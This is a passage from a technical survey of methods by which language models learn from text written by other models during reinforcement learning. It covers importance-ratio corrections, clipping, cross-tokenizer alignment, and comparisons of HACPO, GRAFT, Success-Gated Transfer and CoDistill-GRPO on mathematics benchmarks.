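A further experiment replaced the openings with written hints and compared adaptive hints from a frontier model with adaptive hints the learner wrote itself. The learner wrote its hints from its failed attempts and, when those were not enough, the reference solution. Averaged over five benchmarks, the learner scored 28.3 with GRPO alone, 29.3 with the frontier model's hints and 29.7 with its own. The difference between the two kinds of hint is well within the variation between runs. A stronger model may therefore add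 little as a source of hints when the dataset already includes good solutions. Its solutions matter more on problems that have only a final answer to check against, because the learner then has nothing else to build a hint from.

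## Correcting for text the learner would not have written

The correction that Agrawal and colleagues apply to hints compares the learner with itself, with and without the hint. When a teacher or a peer wrote the text, the correction has to compare the learner with that other model, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to almost every token. Over a long solution these differences add up until the exact correction is useless, so developers use an approximation or share something that needs no correction.

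### Why the exact correction fails between two models

The importance-sampling identity takes two lines to derive. With $\pi$ for the learner, $\mu$ for the source and $f$ for a text's contribution to the gradient,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] &= \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho(y)\,f(y)], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.\end{aligned}$$

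Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ doesn't change the expected value, as long as the source gives some probability to every text the learner could write. The resulting estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many samples.

Suppose the learner's log-probability for each token of a borrowed solution is 0.1 nats (natural-log units) lower than the source's, which means the learner gives each token about 10% less probability. Zhang and colleagues, who had Qwen and Llama models share rollouts, report an average length of 700 tokens for reasoning on MATH. At that length the gap adds up to 70 nats, so the ratio of the learner's probability to the source's for the whole text is $e^{-70}$, or about $4\times10^{-31}$. A borrowed solution with that weight has almost no effect on the update.

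The ratio averages exactly 1 over everything the source might write. If it is near $10^{-31}$ for typical texts, it must be enormous for a few extremely rare ones. No practical sample will contain those rare texts, so the estimate is almost always close to zero.

More samples would not solve the underlying problem, because the identity estimates what the learner's own rollouts would have contributed, and the learner would almost never have written this solution. If all the learner's own attempts fail, an exact correction therefore removes the benefit of the borrowed text along with the bias. Any method that learns much from borrowed text will have some bias, which LUFFY introduces by setting the teacher's probability to 1.

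### Why a larger mismatch makes borrowed text noisier

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, give a bound on the noise. If no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$ and no text's gradient exceeds $G$ in size, the variance of the corrected gradient from one borrowed text is at most

$$A_{\max}^2\,G^2\,\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\big), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho(y)^2]-1.$$

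The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is zero when the two models are identical. Because it squares the ratio, a few texts with large weights can dominate it.

In the example of the two models that count multiples of 6, the learner, model A, divides nine times out of ten, and the source, model B, lists the multiples nine times out of ten. A rollout from B has a weight of 1/9 if it lists and 9 if it divides, so the factor $1+\chi^2$ is $0.9\times(1/9)^2+0.1\times9^2$, or about 8.1. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of borrowed rollouts by this factor gives the number of the learner's own rollouts that would be equally informative, so ten rollouts from B are only slightly more informative than one from A. In 35% of such samples, none of the ten rollouts uses division, the method that A usually uses.

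The variance of the whole-text ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent and each position has a divergence of $\delta$, the variance over $T$ tokens is $(1+\delta)^T-1$. With $\delta=0.01$, the variance is about 1 after 70 tokens and about 1,060 after 700.

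### Ratios that stay usable

The table compares the main alternatives to the whole-text ratio for a text of 700 tokens, with a gap of 0.1 nats at every token.

| Weight applied to a token | At token 70 | At token 700 | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for that token alone (GRPO) | 0.905 | 0.905 | No |
| Product of the ratios up to that token | 0.0009 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | Yes, if advantages are per token |
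| Whole-text ratio | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | Yes |
| Whole-text ratio, length-normalised | 0.905 | 0.905 | No |

GRPO's ratio corrects for the choice of the current token but not for how unlikely the learner was to write the text before it. The running product of these ratios up to the current token corrects for both and leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which only add noise. The proof that it is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far, but the method built on it gives every token the same advantage, taken from the final reward. That method had the best average score of those compared on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, but the text came from an older copy of the learner. When the text comes from a different model, the running product shrinks almost as fast as the whole-text ratio.

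*Length-normalising* takes the $T$-th root of the whole-text ratio, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, uses the normalised ratio, and so do Zhang and colleagues for rollouts shared between models. In the example, length-normalising turns $4\times10^{-31}$ into 0.905, which a training program can use and clip.

Normalising the ratio makes the estimate biased, and the bias depends on length. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that texts with the same average gap per token get the same weight whatever their length. With a gap of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token solution and a 700-token one both get 0.905, although their true weights are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-70}$. *ReSPO* (2026) describes the result as a weighting that moves towards the source as the text gets longer. For a text of $T$ tokens, multiplying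 the source's distribution $\mu$ by the normalised ratio gives a distribution proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$, so at 700 tokens the learner's exponent is only 1/700. The normalised ratio barely corrects for who wrote the text and acts more like a mild preference for text that is likely under the learner.

Shen and colleagues keep the whole-text ratio $W$ and pass it through $W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$, which equals 1 when $W$ is 1 and falls smoothly towards zero for very large and very small ratios. They tested this function on rollouts from older versions of the learner. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base averaged 70.0% over four mathematics benchmarks with it and 59.1% with the best alternative, but on an 8-billion-parameter model the function only tied with the best alternative. A ratio of $4\times10^{-31}$ would get practically no weight, so the function suits a learner's own older rollouts better than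 a teacher's solutions.

### Clipping mattered more than the ratio

Clipping also reduces noise but adds bias. Liu and colleagues show that keeping the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ limits how much any one text can contribute, and that the added bias grows as the true ratios fall further outside this range.

In 2025, Yao and colleagues derived GRPO's update without assuming that the learner wrote the text, then tested the ratio and the clip separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using rollouts from older versions of the model. With the clip in place, GRPO performed almost identically whether or not the ratio was used as a weight. Removing the clip made training collapse. Widening the clip's band from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up training without making it less stable, except when all the rollouts came from the untrained model.

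Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, which tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Removing the ratio as a weight made little difference in GRPO or three of its variants, but removing the clip made training unstable in most cases. The exception was Dr. GRPO, which stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test. It does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so it makes smaller updates.

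Their experiments also showed that clipping does nothing if the learner makes only one update per batch of rollouts, because every ratio is then 1. In that setting, GRPO improved at first but later collapsed, even with a small KL penalty. Their replacement for clipping skips any response to which the learner already gives an average probability above about 0.86 per token. It scored about as well as GRPO on mathematics, stayed stable with single updates, and took about 18% less time because it needs no probabilities from the older policy. However, it would never skip a teacher's solution that is unfamiliar to the learner, so it would not limit learning from borrowed text.

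In both studies, the source was the learner itself at an earlier point. Clipping works differently on another model's text. Suppose a teacher gives a token in a correct solution a probability of 0.50, and the learner gives it 0.01. The ratio is 0.02, and for a positive advantage the clip acts only above 1.2, so the learner's probability could rise to 0.60, 60 times its starting value, before the clip stopped it. On the learner's own text, the clip stops the probability after a 20% rise. On the teacher's correct solutions, the small ratio keeps the initial push weak, but the clip hardly limits how far the probability can rise.

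For a wrong solution, the clip acts below 0.8, so a token with a ratio of 0.02 drops out of the update. Liu and colleagues give an example of why this helps. A learner chooses the right answer 33% of the time, one wrong answer 63% of the time and another wrong answer 4% of the time. Its peer chooses these answers 4%, 4% and 92% of the time. If the learner trains on the peer's answers as though they were its own, most of the update goes into lowering the probability of the wrong answer it rarely gives. That probability moves to its usual wrong answer, and its chance of being right falls slightly. With the peer's real probability in the denominator, the peer's most common wrong answer would have a ratio of about 0.04, and the clip would exclude it.

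### When the two models split text differently

Computing that ratio requires the peer's probability for each of the learner's tokens, but models from different families rarely share a vocabulary. The text is easy to transfer by decoding the peer's tokens and encoding the result with the learner's tokenizer. The probabilities are harder to transfer because one model may split "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm" while the other splits it into "alg" and "orithm".

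Liu and colleagues use whole words as common units. They add up the peer's log-probabilities within each word and divide the total evenly among the learner's tokens for that word. If the peer splits a word into three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.9, −0.2 and −0.1, the total is −1.2, and each of the learner's two tokens gets −0.6.

This keeps the total for the word, and usually for the whole text, but the individual token values are artificial. Suppose the learner gives its two tokens log-probabilities of −1.1 and −0.1, which also add up to −1.2. Both models then give the word the same probability, but the token ratios are 0.61 and 1.65, both outside the usual clipping band. The method is therefore safer for ratios over a whole text than for ratios on single tokens.

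The relative error in the totals stayed below 0.03% between a Qwen3 and a Phi-4 model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while copying probabilities position by position gave errors of about 100%. The word rule failed on scripts such as Chinese and Japanese, which normally put no spaces between words, so Liu and colleagues switched to single characters and kept the error to about 1% or less.

Even when the alignment worked, the models still differed. On 1,280 responses per pair, the median length-normalised ratio was 0.91 between two Qwen models and 0.75 between Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini-Instruct. About 11% of responses fell outside the 0.8–1.2 band in the Qwen pair, compared with 70% in the mixed pair.

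Zhang and colleagues avoid aligning tokens between models by dividing each model's total log-probability by its own token count. Qwen's and Llama's counts differed by only 4% on the same text, so the difference has little effect on the average log-probability per token. For example, if both models assign a solution a log-probability of −210, but one splits it into 700 tokens and the other into 728, the ratio is within about 1% of the correct value of 1. This method works only for length-normalised ratios.

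### Three ways for two models to share what they find

The correction matters only if the learner trains on borrowed text as reinforcement learning data. Liu and colleagues compared that choice with two alternatives, using the same software, rollout budget and settings. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, alongside Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general model, on the MATH training problems. Each model generated five rollouts per problem and kept its own weights and tokenizer.

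*Peer Rollout Pooling* shares whole rollouts. The learner applies GRPO to a pool of ten, five of its own and five of the peer's, with advantages computed over the whole pool. The loss is

$$-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in\text{pool}}\operatorname{mean}_t \min\big(w_t A_y,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_y\big),$$

where $w_t$ is the learner's probability for a token divided by the probability that the model which wrote it gave it, aligned by words where necessary.

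*Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing*, or XGRPO, shares only rewards. The learner trains on its own five rollouts, with the ordinary GRPO loss, but part of each advantage comes from rewards pooled across both models:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{pool}}}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{pool}}}$$

If the learner gets one rollout in five right and the peer gets four in five right, the pooled mean is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the learner alone. Before scaling, the advantage of the learner's successful rollout falls from +0.8 to +0.5, and that of each failure falls from −0.2 to −0.5. If all the learner's rollouts fail and the peer succeeds, the failures get negative advantages instead of zeros, but the update still doesn't show the learner the right answer. In the experiment, the pooled part had a weight of only 0.2.

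*Success-Gated Transfer* shares a single correct solution, and only when the learner needs it. If all five of the learner's rollouts fail and the peer has at least one success, the program picks one of the peer's correct solutions, $y^*$, and adds a small supervised loss:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} - 0.1\,\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The added term is averaged per token. On every other problem the learner trains with plain GRPO. The method uses no importance ratio, so it needs neither the peer's probabilities nor the alignment. If the learner solves a problem 10% of the time and the peer 50%, transfer happens on 57% of visits. Once the learner also reaches 50%, the share falls to 3%.

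| Method | Extra text to process | Result on MATH, compared with GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Rollout Pooling | As much as all the rollouts (3.2 million tokens) | Lower average accuracy |
| XGRPO | None | About equal or slightly better |
| Success-Gated Transfer | 0.65% of the rollouts (21,168 tokens) | Better for both models |

GRPO alone improved accuracy over the untrained models by 16.9% for the mathematics specialist and 21.5% for the general model. With Success-Gated Transfer, the improvements were 17.9% and 25.3%. Both models kept about as much variety in their answers, and moved no further from their starting points, than under GRPO alone.

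Pooling helped the stronger specialist during parts of training but hindered the general model, whose policy moved further from its starting point than under GRPO. The correction was still essential. When Liu and colleagues treated the peer's rollouts as the learner's own, the specialist finished at 58% instead of 69%, and the general model fell from a peak near 54% to 46%. GRPO has been found to work without the ratio, but its rollouts come from an older copy of the learner, which writes nearly what the learner would write, so omitting the correction does little harm. When the text comes from another model, the ratio's denominator also determines which unfamiliar failures the clip excludes.

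They also tested whether the gain came simply from seeing the peer's solutions. They trained each model separately with GRPO, then fine-tuned it on all the correct solutions its peer had produced. The specialist ended 8.1 points below GRPO alone and the general model 6.9 points below. This is evidence against fine-tuning on a peer's text after reinforcement learning, but not against fine-tuning before it, the order in which Limozin and colleagues got their best results.

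### How far the comparison goes

Liu and colleagues applied all three methods only to this pair of models, and trained each configuration once. The gain of 1.0 for the specialist could easily come from variation between runs. The gain of 3.8 for the general model is more convincing, but it still comes from a single run on one benchmark.

The two models also had nearly equal scores, solving 64.8% and 65.4% of a sample of 500 MATH problems. Each solved about a quarter of the problems that the other missed. The experiment therefore shows what models of similar ability can learn from each other, which may differ from what a weak learner can gain from a much stronger teacher.

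Transfer was also rare. In one batch of 256 problems, the specialist received a solution on nine and the general model on seven, while both models failed on 61. On the specialist's nine, the general model had succeeded in only 12 of 45 attempts, so on at least six of those problems it had succeeded just once in five attempts. The specialist might have found some of these answers itself with five more attempts, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

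Further tests applied Success-Gated Transfer to four other groups of models from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The groups trained for 50 steps on a mixture of MATH and six sets of questions on science and everyday reasoning. In the larger Qwen groups, transfer matched or beat GRPO on most tasks. With Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini-Instruct, it gained two to three points on two of the everyday-reasoning sets. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with Ministral-3B-Instruct, transfer gained 10 to 30 points over GRPO on several tasks.

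Those last gains may reflect better answer formatting more than better reasoning. The checker marked a correct answer wrong unless it was an exact match inside a box, and several models scored poorly under this rule before training. One correctly formatted solution from a peer could teach a model the format. In a group of three Qwen models, transfer happened on 9% of MATH problems but on 31% of problems in HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice set. Random guessing would get all five attempts wrong on only 24% of such questions, so many of the failures probably came from formatting or from a strong preference for one wrong option.

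They also ran XGRPO in three of the larger or mixed groups, where it stayed close to GRPO. Pooling has accuracy results only for the original pair. The mismatch between Qwen and Phi is wider, which suggests that pooling would do worse with them. On the project's web page, *Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Ram and colleagues call the gains "real but modest" and do not consider the differences large enough to settle on one method for sharing between model families.

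## Training both models at once and exchanging attempts

Pooling two models' rollouts hurt one of Liu and colleagues' learners, partly because every rollout's advantage was measured against the same average, whichever model wrote it. HACPO and GRAFT also exchange whole rollouts between models that train side by side, but with more control. HACPO shares every rollout and rescales each one by the two models' accuracy and the mismatch between them. GRAFT shares rollouts only where one model has failed completely.

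### HACPO: sharing every rollout

Zhang and colleagues designed HACPO (Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Policy Optimization) for developers who run several models on the same kind of task, such as a small one for quick replies and a larger one for accuracy, and want to improve them all. Two models each attempt every question eight times, and both train on all sixteen attempts.

A plain average over the sixteen would be too high a standard for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one. HACPO therefore converts the peer's rewards to the learner's level. If $P_L$ and $P_P$ are the accuracies of the learner and the peer over the current batch of questions, the learner's baseline for one question with $G$ rollouts per model is

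$$\mu_L = \frac{1}{2G}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^{L} + \frac{P_L}{P_P}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i^{P}\Big).$$

Suppose the learner's accuracy is 0.3 and the peer's is 0.6, and on one question, out of 16 rollouts in total, the learner gets two right and the peer six. Each of the peer's successes counts half in the learner's baseline, which is (2 + 0.5 × 6)/16 = 0.31. Each of the learner's successes counts double in the peer's baseline, which is (6 + 2 × 2)/16 = 0.63. A plain average would give both models a baseline of 0.5.

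HACPO then multiplies the advantage of borrowed text by the ratio of its writer's accuracy to that of the model training on it. The learner doubles the advantage of everything the peer wrote, and the peer halves the advantage of everything the learner wrote. After division by the standard deviation of all sixteen rewards, which is 0.5, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Advantage for the learner | Advantage for the peer |
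|---|---|---|
| Learner's, correct | +1.38 | +0.38 |
| Learner's, wrong | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Peer's, correct | +2.75 | +0.75 |
| Peer's, wrong | −1.25 | −1.25 |

The peer's correct solutions affect the learner's update twice as strongly as the learner's own. The peer's mistakes also count double, including ones the learner would seldom make. The learner now also gets an update from groups in which all its own attempts fail. If the learner had failed all eight times and the peer had succeeded four times, each of the peer's successes would have had an advantage of about +4.0 for the learner.

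Zhang and colleagues prove that the adjusted baseline equals the learner's true accuracy when averaged over all questions, but it can be wrong on individual questions. If the peer always solves a question and the learner never does, the learner's baseline in this example would be 0.25 rather than zero.

The last adjustment reduces the weight of text that is improbable under the learner. HACPO uses the length-normalised importance ratio and, when that ratio is below 1, raises it to the power $1+\alpha$. The 1.7-billion-parameter learner's average ratio on its larger peer's text was about 0.90, so a typical rollout gets a weight of 0.80 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.64 with $\alpha = 3$. HACPO also clips the ratio between 0.8 and 1.0, and raises the lower limit slightly with each update in a step. Under the published formula, a clipped rollout has no gradient, so peer text with a ratio below 0.8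 does not contribute to the learner's update. Without the clip, training a pair of 4- and 8-billion-parameter models became severely unstable.

### A peer that keeps improving

The most informative results come from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base together on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The scores are the smaller model's averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. "Alone" means training with GSPO, the relative of GRPO that HACPO builds on, using sixteen rollouts per question.

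| Training of the 1.7B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.338 |
| On-policy distillation from the untrained 4B model | 0.406 |
| Sharing rollouts with no adjustments | 0.425 |
| HACPO with the untrained 4B model frozen | 0.452 |
| Distillation and GRPO, after the 4B model had trained alone | 0.460 |
| Alone, with double rollouts | 0.465 |
| HACPO, both models training | 0.493 |

Sharing attempts without adjustments was worse than training alone. HACPO with a frozen peer was also worse, probably because the learner overtook the peer. The untrained 4B model scored only 0.412, while the 1.7B model can reach 0.465 without help. Distillation had the same limit and brought the learner to 0.406, almost exactly its teacher's level.

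These comparisons show that a weak frozen peer helps little, but not that joint training beats a strong frozen one. In the closest test, the 4B model trained alone to 0.575 and then taught the smaller model by distillation. The smaller model finished 3.3 points behind the one trained with HACPO, and the two stages took 6 hours 26 minutes, against 5 hours 31 minutes for HACPO. However, this test changed the training method as well as the order. A direct comparison would have used HACPO with the trained 4B model frozen.

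The gain over training alone is 2.8 points, but about 60% of it comes from AIME 2025 and AMC23, two benchmarks with only 70 questions in total. Five repeated runs tested on 500 MATH problems give a better estimate. The smaller model averaged 68.1% with HACPO and 65.2% when trained alone with double rollouts. The larger model averaged 79.9% and 77.0% under the same two conditions. The standard deviations were all below one point, so a gain of nearly three points for this pair looks real.

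Removing either accuracy adjustment eliminated the smaller model's gain. It scored 0.465 without the adjusted baseline and 0.462 without the extra weight on its peer's text. The larger model lost 1.5 points without the adjusted baseline and almost nothing without the weighting. Across five other pairs, HACPO usually helped both models. The clear exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which gained nothing from training with Qwen3-1.7B.

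### GRAFT: replacing only the failed groups

Jang and colleagues argue that sharing on every question is unnecessary. A group that contains both right and wrong rollouts already gives the learner a signal, in text it wrote itself. Their method, GRAFT, leaves those groups alone and works in four steps:

1. It finds the questions on which all eight of the learner's rollouts failed and the peer had at least one success and one failure. A peer group with eight successes is no use, because all its advantages are zero.
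2. It roughly equalises the traffic in the two directions. If one model could receive 20 groups and the other only 8, each receives about 8, starting with the questions on which the writer succeeded most often.
3. It replaces the learner's failed group with the peer's entire group, wrong rollouts included, and keeps the peer's advantages. If the peer solved the question three times in eight, its correct rollouts have an advantage of +1.29 and its wrong ones −0.77.
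4. It drops any rollout that is too unlikely under the learner and weights the rest by how likely they are.

The score in the last step compares the average log-probability per token that each model gives the text:

$$s = \exp(\bar\ell_{\text{learner}} - \bar\ell_{\text{peer}}), \qquad \text{weight} = \begin{cases}\min(s, 1) & \text{if } s > 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, GRAFT keeps a text only if the learner's average log-probability is at most 0.22 nats per token below the peer's. If the peer averages −0.30 and the learner −0.45, the score is 0.86 and the learner trains on the text with that weight. If the learner averages −0.60, the score is 0.74 and GRAFT drops the text, even if the answer is right. Each model uses its own tokens, so the vocabularies don't need to be aligned, but the score then only approximates an importance ratio.

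GRAFT also computes token ratios differently from Liu and colleagues' pooling. It divides by the probability the learner gave the token before the update, rather than the peer's probability. Every ratio therefore starts at 1, and the weight is the only correction for which model wrote the text. Clipping has no effect until the learner's probabilities have changed, so GRAFT trains on the learner's own rollouts first and the peer's last.

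The experiments paired three base models from different families and used the same MATH problems as HACPO. The table gives the change in each learner's average over five mathematics benchmarks, relative to GRPO with the same eight rollouts. Success-Gated Transfer is Liu and colleagues' method of sharing one correct solution.

| Learner | Peer | GRAFT | GRAFT, stored peer rollouts | Success-Gated Transfer | HACPO |
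|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | +4.5 | +2.7 | +2.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM3-3B | +2.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | OctoThinker-3B | +1.6 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | OctoThinker-3B | +0.7 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| OctoThinker-3B | SmolLM3-3B | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Average | | +2.1 | +1.8 | +0.6 | −1.9 |

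Jang and colleagues repeated GRPO and GRAFT three times for each pair, and the average gain was 1.9 points. SmolLM3's score with plain GRPO had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across those runs, so its gain of under one point with OctoThinker could be due to chance. For every method, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

In the first pair, SmolLM3 gained twice as much as Qwen, although Qwen solved a much smaller share of the questions SmolLM3 failed than SmolLM3 solved of those Qwen failed. This is probably because SmolLM3 benefits more from any extra successes. Increasing each model's own rollouts from 8 to 32 raised SmolLM3's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 1.2.

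GRAFT also took less compute, training both models of the first pair in 40.9 GPU-hours, compared with 92.0 for GRPO with 32 rollouts. Its average score was slightly higher. A version of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards and draws new questions came closer in compute, at 50.8 GPU-hours. It achieved a little over half of GRAFT's gain for each model, without using a second model.

### Stored rollouts from a finished run

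In the version with stored rollouts, the peer does not train alongside the learner. Jang and colleagues saved everything the peer wrote during its own earlier GRPO run, and the learner used these rollouts for the same batches of questions. This kept 1.8 of the 2.1 points. For the first pair, it took 23.2 GPU-hours with the rollouts already saved. Producing them takes about another 30, which makes the total higher than for joint training.

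This result helps interpret the poor score of HACPO's frozen peer. The peer in a saved run can't learn from the learner either, but it does improve from step to step. A peer may therefore only need to improve at about the learner's pace, and what it learns from the learner may matter little to the learner. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different methods and models, but anyone who has kept the rollouts of an earlier run could test it easily.

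### Which parts of GRAFT matter

The ablations all use the first pair. These are average scores, in percent.

| Version | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 37.1 | 33.4 |
| No weighting and no threshold | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Weighting without the threshold | 35.2 | 29.9 |
| Randomly chosen questions | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Peer's group added to the failed one, advantages pooled | 33.1 | 30.8 |
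| Peer's correct rollouts only | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| GRAFT's questions, Success-Gated Transfer's update | 34.1 | 31.9 |
| GRAFT's questions, LUFFY's update | 32.5 | 31.4 |
| GRAFT's questions, HACPO's update | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 31.2 |

Controlling the mismatch matters most. When the learner trained on all of the peer's text at full weight, both models did worse than with plain GRPO.

The peer's wrong rollouts are useful too. When GRAFT shared only correct ones, SmolLM3 finished 3.4 points below GRPO and Qwen 1.7 points below. In a mixed group the advantages sum to zero, so the pressure to write like the peer largely cancels, and the model learns mainly from the difference between the peer's correct and wrong solutions. With only correct rollouts, training raises the probability of every token in the peer's text, including tokens that only reflect style. This would explain the result,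 though the experiment doesn't test it directly. Success-Gated Transfer also trains on correct text only, but with a small weight.

The choice of questions matters less than one would expect from the method's design. When Jang and colleagues transferred groups on randomly chosen questions, whether or not the learner had failed them, the method still beat GRPO by 2.1 points with SmolLM3 and by 0.7 points with Qwen.

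The effect of training order is harder to explain. Training on the peer's text first lowered scores by 2.5 and 1.7 points. Jang and colleagues point out that the clip affects more of the peer's tokens when they come last, but even then it affects fewer than one token in 200. SmolLM3 also did worse with a random order than with the peer's text first, although the random order clipped more tokens. Something other than clipping is probably responsible.

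Differences of about two points in this table may not be meaningful. SmolLM3 scored 35.2 with no threshold, 34.2 with a threshold of 0.7, 37.1 with 0.8 and 36.1 with 0.9, and the dip at 0.7 looks like noise. Jang and colleagues chose 0.8 based on this pair and kept it for the others. The average gain on the two pairs not used to choose the threshold was 1.5 points.

### Why HACPO failed in GRAFT's tests

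HACPO improved nearly every model in its own paper and fell below plain GRPO in five of six cases in GRAFT's. Both papers used the same training problems, the same learning rate and eight rollouts per model. The main differences are these:

| | HACPO's own tests | HACPO in GRAFT's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the training problems | One | Three |
| Pairs of models | Four from one family, two mixed | Three, all mixed |
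| Settings for borrowed text | Adjusted for each pair | One released configuration for all |
| Length limit for test answers | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

Zhang and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that mixing model families caused the two-point loss. That is the obvious explanation, since models from different families differ more in what they write. But compared with plain GRPO, their learners gained about 2.5 points on average with a peer from the same family and about 2.2 with a peer from another. The second average covers only four learners, one of which gained nothing, but a difference of about 0.3 points can't turn a gain into a loss of two points.

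With longer training, GRPO might catch up after HACPO's faster early learning, or HACPO might damage the learner. Both papers tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 MATH problems, which allows a rough check. In HACPO's paper, the model scored 68.2% with GRPO and 69.0% with HACPO after one pass. In GRAFT's tests, it scored 70.7% with GRPO, and 63.7% and 66.9% with HACPO and two different peers. GRPO's score was slightly higher in GRAFT's tests, but HACPO's scores were lower, so GRPO catching up can explain at most part of the difference.

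Damage from long training doesn't explain the result well either. With SmolLM3 as its peer, Qwen reached its best HACPO checkpoint about a quarter of the way through training, within the first pass over the data. Jang and colleagues reported that checkpoint, so any later decline did not lower HACPO's reported score, which was still four points below GRPO's best.

Poorly matched settings are the most likely remaining explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose the power $\alpha$, the lower clipping limit and its rate of increase separately for each pair. In one of their own tests, changing $\alpha$ alone moved the 1.7B learner's score on MATH between 63.0% and 66.8%, a wider range than the method's whole gain over training alone. Jang and colleagues ran the released configuration on pairs it had not been adjusted for. They also tried removing its KL penalty and using smaller batches, both of which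 made it worse, but they describe no search over $\alpha$ or the clipping limits. Poorly matched settings would be a weakness of HACPO as well as of the test, because GRAFT used the same threshold for all three pairs.

HACPO's update did badly even on the questions that GRAFT had selected, so the problem is how it trains on borrowed text, not how much it borrows. The only learner that gained from HACPO in these tests was OctoThinker, the weakest of the three models, when it trained with SmolLM3, the strongest. Running GRAFT on the two Qwen models that gained three points from HACPO would settle much of the disagreement, but Jang and colleagues tested no pair from a single family.

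### CoDistill-GRPO: the small model writes for both

Generating rollouts takes up much of the cost of GRPO, and a small model generates them more cheaply than a large one. CoDistill-GRPO, in which Kwon and colleagues train a large and a small model together, uses the small model's rollouts for both. The large model gets the ordinary reward and corrects for the source of the text with an importance ratio, which has the small model's probability for each token as its denominator. The small model's reward has an extra term:

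$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{small}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $N$ is the maximum length of a rollout and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. On average, the term penalizes reverse KL divergence from the large model. Suppose $N$ is 1,000, $\alpha$ is 1, and a rollout has 400 tokens. If the large model gives each token a log-probability 0.1 nats lower than the small model does, the reward falls by 0.04. If the gap is 0.5 nats, it falls by 0.20. Both penalties are smaller than the reward for a correct answer.

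The term also lets groups in which every rollout fails affect the update. Two wrong rollouts with penalties of 0.04 and 0.20 no longer have equal rewards, so the update favours the one to which the large model assigns higher probability. This moves the small model towards the large one's way of writing, but it does so by reinforcing a wrong answer.

Kwon and colleagues generate 14 rollouts per question and train on the four with the highest combined reward and the four with the lowest. In some runs, the large model also writes the first 50 tokens of each rollout during the first pass over the data. In principle, the probability ratio for those tokens should have the large model's probability as its denominator, but this correction did worse than treating the tokens as the small model's own. Having the large model write the opening tokens throughout training made learning unstable.

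The small model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the large one Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the small model's accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training of the small model | Minerva | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 32.6 |
| GRPO | 25.9 | 47.1 |
| KDRL | 27.1 | 48.3 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, $\alpha = 1$ | 29.1 | 48.8 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, $\alpha = 2$ | 32.0 | 49.2 |
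| CoDistill-GRPO, $\alpha = 1$, with hints | 28.3 | 49.9 |

The main result is a six-point lead over GRPO on Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions. This lead accounts for about three quarters of the method's average gain at $\alpha = 2$. That version did no better than GRPO on two of the other three benchmarks.

KDRL is the more interesting comparison because it is close to the test that HACPO's experiments lack, a strong frozen teacher against a teacher that is still training. It uses the same kind of reward, but the large model first trains with GRPO and then stays frozen. With $\alpha = 1$ and no hints in either case, joint training scored 0.5 points higher, which is too small a difference to count for much. Joint training does avoid the separate run for the large model.

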